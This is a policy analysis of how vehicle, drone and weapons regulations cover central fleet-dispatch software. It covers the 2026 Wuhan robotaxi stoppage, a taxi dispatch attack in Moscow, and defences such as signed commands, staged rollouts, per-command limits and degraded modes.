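The American argument that existing law suffices is stronger than it first appears. The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts these weapons severely, and that rigorous legal reviews should lead to many of the limits it proposes. On the ICRC's reading of the law, no commander could lawfully give the twelve-hour river order without much tighter conditions. But states disagree about what the law requires, and another army's lawyers might approve the same order. A treaty would settle more of those disagreements before the fleets go into action.

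Another objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. A frightened soldier may shoot someone who is surrendering, whereas a drone has no life to protect. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the UN talks, refers to the "humanitarian and security benefits" of such weapons. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence because it does not compare autonomous weapons with soldiers in the same situations.

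A better answer is that an orchestrator that makes fewer mistakes per strike could still harm more civilians if it strikes much more often. For example, if soldiers make 50 strikes and 2% are wrong, that is one wrongful strike, while an orchestrator that halves the error rate but makes 400 strikes would make four.

Opponents also argue that a ban would bind only those who comply. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up landmines before their rivals do, although the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the 1997 ban. The ICRC's best example of success is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had fielded the weapons. Autonomous weapons are already in use, though mostly against objects, so the ban on targeting people still has some chance of coming early. A country that obeyed it could still use autonomous weapons against tanks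 and missiles, which limits what it would give up.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count the submunitions in a cluster bomb, but a drone that targets tanks may look identical to one that targets people. With an orchestrator, a government could change the target profile of a whole fleet in one software update.

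## Which transport rules and standards reach the orchestrator?

Civil regulators can examine fleet software more easily than weapons inspectors can, because a robotaxi company needs their permission to operate. Yet most of their rules barely apply to the orchestrator, mainly because they cover the "dynamic driving task", a term from the engineering society SAE for what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The definitions in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* exclude "strategic functions such as trip scheduling, selection of destinations and waypoints", which make up most of an orchestrator's work.

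Suppose an orchestrator sends forty robotaxis into a street that has room for fifteen, and they block a fire engine. A program may have crashed, an intruder may have taken over the server, or the planner may have worked as its designers intended but ignored the street's width. Existing rules deal best with intrusions and worst with harm caused by a planner that worked as intended.

### Engineering standards for cars

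ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by faulty electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often cars are in situations where the fault could cause that harm, and how easily people could prevent it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop the part. The standard applies to systems installed in series-production road vehicles, so it covers a brake controller that fails to respond to a command but not a program that crashes on a remote server.

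ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misidentifies a white lorry as sky. It is therefore relevant to the planner that worked as intended. The standard focuses on the vehicle's functions but also covers remote operation and back-office messages that can affect the vehicle's decisions. Engineers could use it to study a dispatch message that sends a car towards floodwater. It is less useful for the forty robotaxis, because each car's order would be harmless by itself.

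ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing cars at Levels 3 and 4 of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its operational design domain. The document combines both kinds of safety analysis with some cybersecurity, but its subject is still the vehicle.

UL 4600 goes furthest toward covering the orchestrator. It lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including maintenance and any outside support that the argument relies on. If an operator argues that its cars will not block a fire engine because the dispatch software limits how many enter a street, an assessor can ask for proof that the limit works. But UL 4600 is voluntary, and the operator decides what its safety case claims, so an operator that writes only about individual cars may never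 have to defend its dispatch software.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations come in two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a different group that includes the United States and China.

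Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, probably at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The global text binds nobody directly. According to the Federal Register, the American government's official journal, each country decides which parts to bring into its own law and gives notice if it cannot adopt them.

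The two texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach would suit an orchestrator, since a test track with three cars cannot reproduce a crowded city. But *Automated Driving Systems* also says that the safety case has to show that the vehicle can perform the dynamic driving task. That task excludes choosing destinations and planning routes, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

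Governments have started to discuss the people and systems that support vehicles remotely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper of October 2026 that divides remote support into remote assistance, remote driving, remote termination (which disables automated driving until someone withdraws the order) and remote fleet management (in which a person observes vehicles without driving them).

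Dispatch software fits none of these well, because it does more than observe vehicles but neither drives them nor responds to their requests for help. Remote termination is also a concern, because one order to a whole fleet could stop hundreds of cars at once.

Britain suggests agreeing on definitions first, without adding requirements. Later rules could specify how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Such rules would help a car whose request for help goes unanswered, but not one that receives a prompt but unwise order. The second phase of the UN work runs until at least 2028, so there is time to add the orchestrator.

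### Security and updates

UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity requires a vehicle manufacturer to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes attacks through back-end servers and disruption of the services those servers provide. A manufacturer that runs its own orchestrator therefore has to consider an intruder who uses it to send forty cars into one street, but the regulation does not require it to consider a badly designed planner that gives the same order.

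The duty also falls on the manufacturer applying for vehicle approval. If a taxi company buys robotaxis and directs them with software from a third firm, the manufacturer can protect the connection to the car but may know little about the dispatch server.

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to record which software each vehicle runs, check whether an update affects anything regulators have approved, and make sure the update installs safely. Replacing a planner that runs on a server changes no software in the vehicle, so an operator could do it overnight without triggering these checks, even though it could change where every car in the fleet goes the next morning.

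The Netherlands has proposed a system for managing AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as an addition to the existing safety, security and update systems. It would regulate how companies handle data, test models and control changes, and companies would not need a new approval for every model update. If it also covered learned models outside the vehicle, regulators could check how an operator manages changes to its planner without examining each version.

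### China's national standard

China has moved faster towards binding requirements. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that GB 44721-2026 will take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not to automated parking. It requires automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Regulators will assess the company's safety management and its documents, and outside laboratories will confirm the results on test tracks, on roads and in simulation.

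The standard also defines what triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre and how a vehicle must carry it out. For a fleet, it matters greatly whether the triggers include a lost connection or an unanswered request for help. Internet Info Agency mentions neither, so the reported requirement that vehicles handle those cases on board remains unconfirmed. Even a clear requirement would not settle where many cars should stop if they all lose contact at once.

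A Chinese delegate told the UN talks in January that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Internet Info Agency describes four areas, which do not include dispatch: safety management, driving, communication with users, and testing. China covers cybersecurity and software updates in two separate standards, GB 44495 and GB 44496, which also concern vehicles.

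### California's 2026 rules

Of the road regulators discussed here, California comes closest to regulating a fleet as a whole. Its new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, cover both testing and commercial service. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer commercial service. Each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Twenty light vehicles could complete both stages by driving 5,000 miles each, so a company could meet the mileage requirement without ever having forty cars on the same street at once.

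A company must describe its safety case, meaning its case that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must cover functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The law firm Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must address, including remote operations, fleet maintenance, incident response and the intended use of the vehicles. A company may state its expected fleet size when it describes the intended use.

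California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so companies have to explain which standards and methods they used. A company can use UL 4600 and include its orchestrator in the safety argument, but nothing clearly requires it to. The required claim concerns the automated driving system, which the rules define as technology that performs the dynamic driving task.

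California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to demand any further information it considers necessary to judge whether an autonomous vehicle is safe to operate, and to consult outside experts. An official could use this power to request the limits on how many cars the software sends to one district, but could also approve the application without seeing them.

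Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff an emergency telephone line for first responders whenever their cars are on public roads, and to answer within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters beside a car must be able to reach remote staff just as fast through a voice link in the vehicle. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The rule makes no exception for times when many cars are stuck at once, when a company would find it hardest to comply.

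**Orders to the whole fleet.** Emergency officials can send a company a "geofencing message" telling it to keep its cars out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This is the law's most direct requirement on the orchestrator, because only fleet-level software can carry out such an order for hundreds of cars that quickly.

The two-minute limit applies to when the company sends the instruction, not to when the cars leave. If 15 robotaxis a minute are entering the district, another 30 may arrive before the instruction goes out, and a car stuck in a jam cannot leave. An earlier draft banned vehicles from operating in the area until officials reopened it. The department changed this after companies objected that it went beyond state law. In its press release, the department still says that cars already inside must exit and no others may enter,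 which is stricter than the wording of the duty.

The rule took effect three days before the Fourth of July gridlock in San Francisco, but it suits a sudden fire better than a planned fireworks show because California defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected occurrence. A company also has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so an official who asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

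**Remote staff.** The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to explain how it assigns requests for help and decides how many remote assistants must be available at a given time. Assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. Remote drivers face stricter conditions, including a good driving record, and their employer must assess the risk of fatigue. The final rules also apply these duties to commercial fleets.

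The final definitions in California's rules list dispatching as a form of remote support, but only when a remotely located human does it. A program that sends forty cars down a narrow street therefore falls outside the definition, even though a remote human dispatcher doing the same thing would fall within it.

Police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. Covington reports that the company must respond within 72 hours. A notice can deal with a car that blocks a junction, but dispatch software that sends too many cars to the same district breaks no traffic law. Police would have to write notices for the individual cars, even though the mistake was in the software.

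**Changes and penalties.** Seven kinds of change require an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, for example on bad weather
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

The list does not include replacing the dispatch software or tripling the fleet. After a problem, however, the department can reduce the number of cars in an area, immediately if there is an imminent hazard. California can therefore impose the kind of fleet limit that Koopman and Cummings want, but it normally does so after something has gone wrong.

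The definition of cybersecurity includes "backend logistics". Companies must also certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting attacks and false control commands. Like the UN rules, these provisions focus more on intruders in the server than on bad plans produced by the server itself.

The emergency-line and geofencing duties apply only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Heavy driverless trucks, which the same rules allow on California's roads for the first time, are exempt. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates robotaxi services separately, and the new rules do not change its requirements.

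The rules may not all remain in force. Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to sue and that some politicians want to overturn the rules. Some design requirements may also conflict with federal authority over vehicles. The geofencing duty has firmer support because a state law passed in 2024 already requires it.

The US federal road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on remote assistance, safety cases and fleet operations. These could be the first federal guidance to clearly cover the orchestrator, but companies would not have to follow them.

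### Drone traffic services need certificates

Aviation regulators have gone further because drones from different companies share airspace. In the European Union, a country can designate airspace as "U-space", where drone operators must use a certified traffic service. The service identifies drones, warns of restricted areas, shares traffic information and authorises flights. Before authorising a flight, it checks whether the route would cross that of another authorised flight at the same time. Emergency flights and other special operations have priority, and the service handles other requests in the order they arrive.

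The company providing this service needs its own certificate and must show that it can run the service safely and without interruption. A regulator can therefore act against a faulty coordinator even if every drone meets its own standards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a similar division in August 2025. Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, and Part 146 would cover the companies whose automated services keep those drones apart. A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones under a simpler permit, but would need a certificate and a safety management system for a larger fleet.

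A certified traffic service does only part of an orchestrator's job. It decides whether a drone may use a piece of airspace at a given time, but not which drone delivers which parcel. It prevents two drones from booking the same space, much as rail signalling keeps two trains off the same section of track, but an operator's software can still send too many drones to one landing site.

On roads, such a service could bind only the fleets that take part, but it would solve a problem that separate safety cases cannot. Suppose two robotaxi companies each promise to send no more than ten cars into a street with room for fifteen. Both could keep their promises and still send too many cars between them. Only a city or a shared service can set a limit for both fleets together.

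### Warehouses and mines

Industrial standards treat vehicles and central software as parts of one system. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as robots that carry pallets, and "their systems", which include control software on the truck or separate from it. Most of the detailed requirements still concern the truck's own functions, such as braking, controlling speed and detecting people. A factory can often meet them by showing that a truck will stop for a worker whatever command the central software sends.

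ISO 17757, for automated earth-moving and mining machines, covers the orchestrator more fully. Its safety requirements apply to the machine and to the software and infrastructure around it, including task planning, communications and the system that supervises the site. At a mine like Rio Tinto's, an assessor can ask how the central system assigns trucks to roads and who may enter the area where the trucks operate.

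This is possible because a mine operator controls its site. It decides which vehicles enter, maintains the roads and can stop all work at once. It is also usually responsible for both the trucks and the people near them. A robotaxi operator controls none of the streets it uses, so its regulator would have to adapt the mining standard rather than copy it. The principle that the task planner is part of the system under assessment transfers best.

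### The answers side by side

"Partly" in this table means that the instrument addresses the subject only in general terms or for some of the system.

| Instrument | Vehicle | Remote staff | Orchestrator | Security | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic faults | No | No | No | Vehicle software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | If they affect a vehicle's decisions | If its messages affect a vehicle's decisions | No | Vehicle functions |
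| ISO/TS 5083 | Yes | Only as support for the vehicle | Only as support for the vehicle | Partly | Vehicle software |
| UL 4600 | Yes | If the safety case relies on them | If the safety case relies on it | Partly | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Under discussion | No | Through Regulation 155 | Through Regulation 156 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Security only | No | As a server open to attack | Yes | Protection from tampering |
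| UN Regulation 156 | Software only | No | No | Protection of updates | Vehicle software |
| GB 44721-2026 | Yes | Unconfirmed | None reported | Separate standard | Separate standard |
| California, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Emergency orders and fleet limits | Yes, including the back end | Seven changes, none to dispatch software |
| Drone traffic services (EU rule, US proposal) | Separate rules | Separate rules | Traffic service, but not task assignment | Yes | Through oversight of the provider |
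| ISO 3691-4 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little | Little |
| ISO 17757 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including task planning | Partly | Partly |

### Robotaxi technology on an army base

A contest that the US Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched in May 2026 falls between these regimes. The $30 million contest, called ROADS, aims to bring commercial self-driving technology to military bases. The department has more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks for moving people and supplies around its sites, according to DIU (2026). Most stand idle for 22 to 23 hours a day, so the contest seeks dispatch and fleet coordination as well as self-driving vehicles.

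DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* describes a contest in which up to ten companies would give live demonstrations, and some would then run a small fleet on a base for three to four months or longer. The winners should be able to deliver up to 1,000 vehicles within a year after the contest ends. Vehicles may operate without a driver on a base "potentially preceding regulatory clearance for public roads".

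It is unclear which rules would apply to the orchestrator. California's permits cover public roads, which probably excludes streets behind a guarded gate, although some bases have roads that the public can use. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the vehicles are unarmed. MIL-STD-882E could require a detailed analysis of the dispatch functions, but the solicitation does not mention it. The solicitation calls for "established" commercial standards without naming any, and most commercial standards for cars do not cover the orchestrator.

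The contract will therefore matter more than the regulations. DIU expects companies to expand automation and dispatch during the pilot "as the safety case matures". This is sensible if the first safety case already sets limits, such as five vehicles at low speed and none near the base's fire station, but less so if the fleet grows before the safety argument is made. The army could remove the doubt by using the contract to require a safety case for the dispatch software and by naming the officer who approves each expansion.

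The applicable rules could also change during a single trip. If a driverless van leaves a Californian base for a nearby depot, the state's permit system applies from the gate, although the same orchestrator still directs the van. Experience on the base would help the developers but might not count towards a state permit, because California's minimum mileage refers to public roads.

### Text that would close the gap

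On public roads, no rule discussed here clearly requires an operator to show that its orchestrator will not create danger while working as designed. That omission can be defended, since taxi passengers choose destinations too and regulators have never required a safety case from a taxi firm's dispatcher. But the dispatch decision carries more of the risk when the cars drive themselves. If a dispatcher sends forty human drivers into a narrow street, most of them will see the problem and turn away, whereas forty cars with the same software may all make the same choice.

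California could close much of the gap with one more required element in the safety case:

> The manufacturer shall show that software assigning vehicles to places, routes or times does not create an unreasonable risk, including by crowding roads, blocking emergency access or stranding vehicles.

This sentence would cover the planner that does not account for street width, whether it uses a learned model or ordinary code. The company would also have to state measurable limits, since it could hardly support the claim without them.

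An eighth entry in the list of changes that require an amended permit should refer to these limits rather than the code, because operators change their dispatch software so often. A company would then need approval to raise the maximum number of cars in a district, lower the minimum battery charge for a trip, or expand the fleet beyond the size its safety case assumes.

Regulators would need reports about groups of vehicles to check whether the limits work. California already collects data on cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, but its draft definition counts a car only if someone has to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then leaves by itself would apparently not count. A better rule would require a report whenever, say, five cars from one fleet stand still within 200 metres of each other for more than five minutes with no normal traffic reason.

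These changes would still place the duty on the manufacturer, which may not run the orchestrator. In the UN talks, Britain and its vehicle approval agency are considering whether an automated driving system could be approved as a separate unit, as tyres and lights are, so that its supplier is audited separately. Regulators could extend that idea to dispatch software. The British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would be worse for an orchestrator that directs vehicles from several manufacturers, so the approval would have to state what the software assumes about each vehicle and who must check those assumptions.

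## What happens when the centre fails, errs or is taken over?

Anyone who approves dispatch software also needs to know what the vehicles will do if it stops communicating or sends them all a bad command. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. AP (2026) called it the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China.

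### The Wuhan stoppage

Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had stopped on elevated ring roads, which have fast traffic and no traffic lights. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes how they did not pull over, and some stood in the fast lane with vehicles passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

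Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into traffic. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that one passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place.

HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report, says a passenger surnamed Lu found the emergency button no use and had calls from the back-seat screen keep cutting off. After nearly two hours his car drove itself to the hard shoulder, and he stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. The emergency line did work for some people, including a passenger quoted by AP who pressed the button, heard that staff were on their way, and got out alone.

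Reports differ on how many cars stopped. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives 80 to 100. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters said at least 100, and Carscoops (2026) gives about 200. The size of the Wuhan fleet is also uncertain. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 cars, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. The share that stopped could therefore be anywhere from 8% to half.

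That share is a clue to the cause, because nearly every car on the road would probably have stopped if they had all lost the central system. A partial stoppage could come from a fault in one server, phone network or software version, or from a command sent to a selected group.

### The permit freeze and the restart

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Two weeks later, China's industry, public security and transport ministries told local authorities to inspect their own road tests and fix any problems, as Wang and Woo reported for Reuters. National regulators also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's competitors could keep running their existing services.

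The regulators finished their review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (24 July 2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

By 3 August passengers could book rides in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the restarted service kept to outlying areas with simpler roads and stayed out of the crowded centre. In one of the three districts, people could place orders but waited a long time without any car accepting them.

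### Competing accounts of the cause

Wuhan's police blamed a "system failure" in their preliminary statement. That could mean almost anything, from a crashed server to a faulty update.

Much of the Chinese press favours a lost connection as the explanation. On this account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform (the remote servers that support the fleet), and their software responded with a minimal risk manoeuvre, in this case stopping where they were. 凤凰网科技 presents this as fact but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was a more likely cause than a driving software failure. Apollo Go's customer service also told passengers there was a network problem.

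Other reports blame Baidu's engineers. According to Carscoops, an unnamed source said that they had commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews, a Taiwanese outlet that credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes this as the preliminary finding of the official investigation and says that the engineers acted without authorisation. Both reports may go back to the same source, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

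The passengers' accounts fit a gradual fault slightly better than a sudden command. According to HK01, one woman told reporters that her car had warned of a problem from the start of the trip and drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped. FintecDaily quotes another passenger who noticed that the car was jerky as soon as it set off. Two recollections are not enough to show which explanation is right, and both could be true if, for example, the command to collect data overloaded the connection.

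An official report could decide between them. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In late July, The Star reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, and in early September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not explained the fault or its repairs. No final report appears to have been published since. Regulators so far have let the industry grow again while competitors had no public explanation to check their own systems against.

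### What each account would mean

If the cars lost their link, supporters of the vehicle-first view can argue that Baidu did not follow their advice, which is that a car should be safe whatever the orchestrator does, including when it does nothing. One car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, which suggests that at least some of the vehicles still worked and could have left the traffic lanes much earlier. Wang, apparently writing about the same passenger, reports that the car pulled off only after its emergency call system had responded, so it may have needed permission rather than a repair.

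A stop command would be a harder case for the vehicle-first view. The typical monitor overrides a dangerous order by braking, so it is not designed to reject an order to brake. To protect the passengers in Wuhan, the monitor would have had to treat a halt in the fast lane as a hazard and keep driving to a safer place to stop.

People who want a separate safety case for the orchestrator can cite both accounts. In Leveson's method, a command to stop in moving traffic is clearly a command "given when unsafe". A lost link is a hazard of the whole fleet, because the operator has to show where a hundred cars can go if they all need to stop. A server crash, which would fit the police statement, would also support their argument.

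Defence ministries would ask who had the authority to order the cars to stop. If engineers could halt cars in traffic without approval, Baidu lacked the chain of command that the ministries rely on. But an accountable person can also approve a bad order, and punishing that person later doesn't help a passenger stuck on a flyover. If the cars stopped because the link failed, nobody made a decision, and the ministries' staged trials would be more useful than an accountable commander. Testers could have cut the connection to five cars on a quiet road and observed how the cars responded.

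The argument for forbidden decisions mainly concerns force against people and is little help when a radio link fails. But if the stop-command account is accurate, a similar rule might have worked there. An operator could forbid anyone to halt moving cars in a traffic lane to collect data, however useful. Such a rule is easier to check than a requirement to use good judgement.

### Why so many vehicles stop together

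Under any of these accounts, the cars shared a cause. Reliability engineers describe such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which they developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. Let Q be the probability that a given vehicle stops on a given day, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to the whole fleet. Then:

- (1 − β)Q is the probability that the vehicle stops because of a fault of its own.
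- βQ is the probability that the whole fleet stops.

Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles, each with Q = 1 in 10,000. If β is zero, every failure is independent. One car stops about every 100 days, and two stop on the same day about once in 56 years. The probability that all 100 stop on any given day is 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

If 1% of the failures are shared, the probability that the whole fleet stops on a given day is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. That is about once in 2,700 years, but it is far more likely than all the vehicles failing independently on the same day.

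Both fleets average 0.01 stopped cars a day, or one per 10,000 vehicle-days, so a regulator who looks only at stops per vehicle cannot tell them apart.

Better on-board parts reduce only the failures that affect vehicles individually. If a manufacturer made those failures ten times rarer, the risk of a fleet-wide stop would stay at one in a million. Adding vehicles does not change that risk, but a shared failure strands ten times as many cars in a fleet of 1,000 as in a fleet of 100.

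The 1% is only an illustration, and real fleets have done much worse. A fleet with one mass stop in three years has a shared failure rate about a thousand times higher than in the example. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had several mass stops within months. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports that Cruise cars in San Francisco lost contact with the company's servers at least four times from May 2022 onwards, and that nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June.

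Cruise also operated the roughly ten robotaxis that stopped in North Beach in August 2023. The company said a music festival had overloaded the phone network and delayed its contact with the cars. Operators therefore had good reason to plan for lost connections years before the Wuhan stoppage.

The beta-factor model is crude because it treats a shared failure as all or nothing, whereas only part of the Wuhan fleet stopped. Operators can make partial failures more likely than total ones by dividing a fleet into groups with separate servers and phone networks. Suppose the 100 cars form five groups of 20, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a shared failure. Shared failures will then happen five times as often as in the undivided fleet, but each will stop only 20 cars. The average number of stopped cars is unchanged, but tow trucks and call centres can cope with 20 far more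 easily than with 100. The benefit disappears if all five groups run the same faulty software.

### When someone else gives the orders

An intruder can also use central control against the fleet. On 1 September 2022, false orders sent dozens of Moscow taxis to the same part of the city. Yandex, which runs the taxi service, confirmed the attack and said drivers spent about 40 minutes in the resulting jam.

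The attackers did not need to control any cars, because each order looked like an ordinary fare and each driver saw only one. Human drivers are therefore a limited safeguard against bad dispatching, at least until they can see the traffic jam. A monitor on board a driverless taxi would have accepted such an order too, but software that counted the cars heading for one district could have detected the pattern.

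A vehicle's manufacturer may also have more access than its operator realises. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one of the buses, had remote access to that bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to its battery and power supply controls. Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. Ruter did not report that Yutong had used this access to stop or disable a bus.

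The Moscow attackers misused an ordinary service, while in Norway the concern is that a legitimate supplier might misuse its access or have its systems taken over. In both cases the commands could pass as genuine. The consequences could be much worse for an army, because an enemy who took over its orchestrator might ground its whole drone fleet just before an attack or send it over hostile air defences.

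### Four defences

**Signed commands.** The sender uses a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, from the command, and the vehicle checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the command on the way. A time stamp lets the vehicle reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. But a signature proves who sent a command without showing whether the command is wise. In Wuhan, signatures would not have restored a lost link, and the cars would have accepted a signed stop command from Baidu's own engineers. Requiring a second person's signature for risky commands could have helped if that person had time to ask why the cars needed to stop.

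In a **staged rollout**, the operator sends a change to a few vehicles, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault affects a fraction q of vehicles, the chance that at least one of the first n vehicles reveals it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 10% of the fleet, that chance is 65% with ten vehicles and 96% with thirty.

Because the command stopped every car, the Baidu engineers would have seen the problem before it reached an expressway if they had tried it first on one parked car and then on one moving car with a safety driver. A staged rollout could also have limited the effects of a lost link, but only if a recent software change had caused it. It does not help against dormant faults that appear in every car at once, such as a security certificate that expires across the fleet on the same evening.

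**Limits on how many vehicles one command may affect.** A separate program can count the vehicles that receive a risky command and, once they reach a set limit, block the command for any others until someone approves it. If the limit for a stop command were five cars in any ten minutes, stopping 100 cars without approval would take more than three hours, long enough for staff to notice the first blocked lanes. The program must count vehicles over time, because an intruder could otherwise avoid the limit by sending each car a separate command.

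The limit also has to run outside the orchestrator, with its own keys and administrators, so that an intruder who controls the orchestrator can't remove the limit. A limit like this would have kept the Wuhan stoppage small if a stop command caused it, but would have been useless if the cars lost their link and stopped without a command.

**Degraded modes** are limited ways of operating that a vehicle can fall back on when it loses support. A robotaxi without a connection might accept no new passengers, leave the expressway at the next exit and park. 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft of China's national standard completed on 16 June requires vehicles to rely on their own systems when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

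In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for a minimum standard for the condition in which an automated car comes to rest. He has urged SAE for four years to add one to its definitions, and he sees the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco's junctions during the 2025 blackout as proof that it is needed. With such a standard, a company could no longer call every stop a minimal risk condition regardless of where the car stopped.

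A good degraded mode also has to work for many cars at once. While the link is up, the orchestrator could reserve a different stopping place for each car and renew the reservation every few minutes. If the link failed, each car would already have a place to stop, and ten cars would not head for a lay-by that holds four. City centres may not have enough free places, in which case the operator would have to run fewer cars there.

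The table compares how much each defence would have helped in Wuhan, under each of the two detailed accounts, and how much it helps against an intruder in the orchestrator's server.

| Defence | Lost cloud link | Engineers' stop command | Intruder in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commands | No | Only with a second person's approval | Only if the intruder cannot use the keys |
| Staged rollout | Only if a software change broke the link | Yes | No, unless a separate system enforces it |
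| Limits on vehicles per command | No | Yes | Yes, if the limit runs outside the server |
| Degraded modes | Yes | Only if "stop" means "stop somewhere safe" | Partly, if staff can disconnect the server |

The police statement alone is too vague for its own column. If a faulty update caused the "system failure", a staged rollout would have been the best protection. If a server crashed without any recent change, degraded modes and separate server groups would have helped most.

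Degraded modes look like the best first investment for a robotaxi operator, because they address the lost connections that have repeatedly stopped Cruise's cars and may have stopped Baidu's. They do not replace a limit on commands, because a car will not use its plan for a lost connection when the connection is working but delivers a bad order.

Limits on commands can be a problem in emergencies, when somebody may need to reach every vehicle immediately. California gives robotaxi companies two minutes to direct their fleets away from an emergency area, and a commander who learns that a target is a hospital must be able to call off every drone at once. A limit of five vehicles per ten minutes would make both impossible. Operators therefore need different limits for different commands, such as no limit on "do not enter this district" and a strict limit on "stop where you are".

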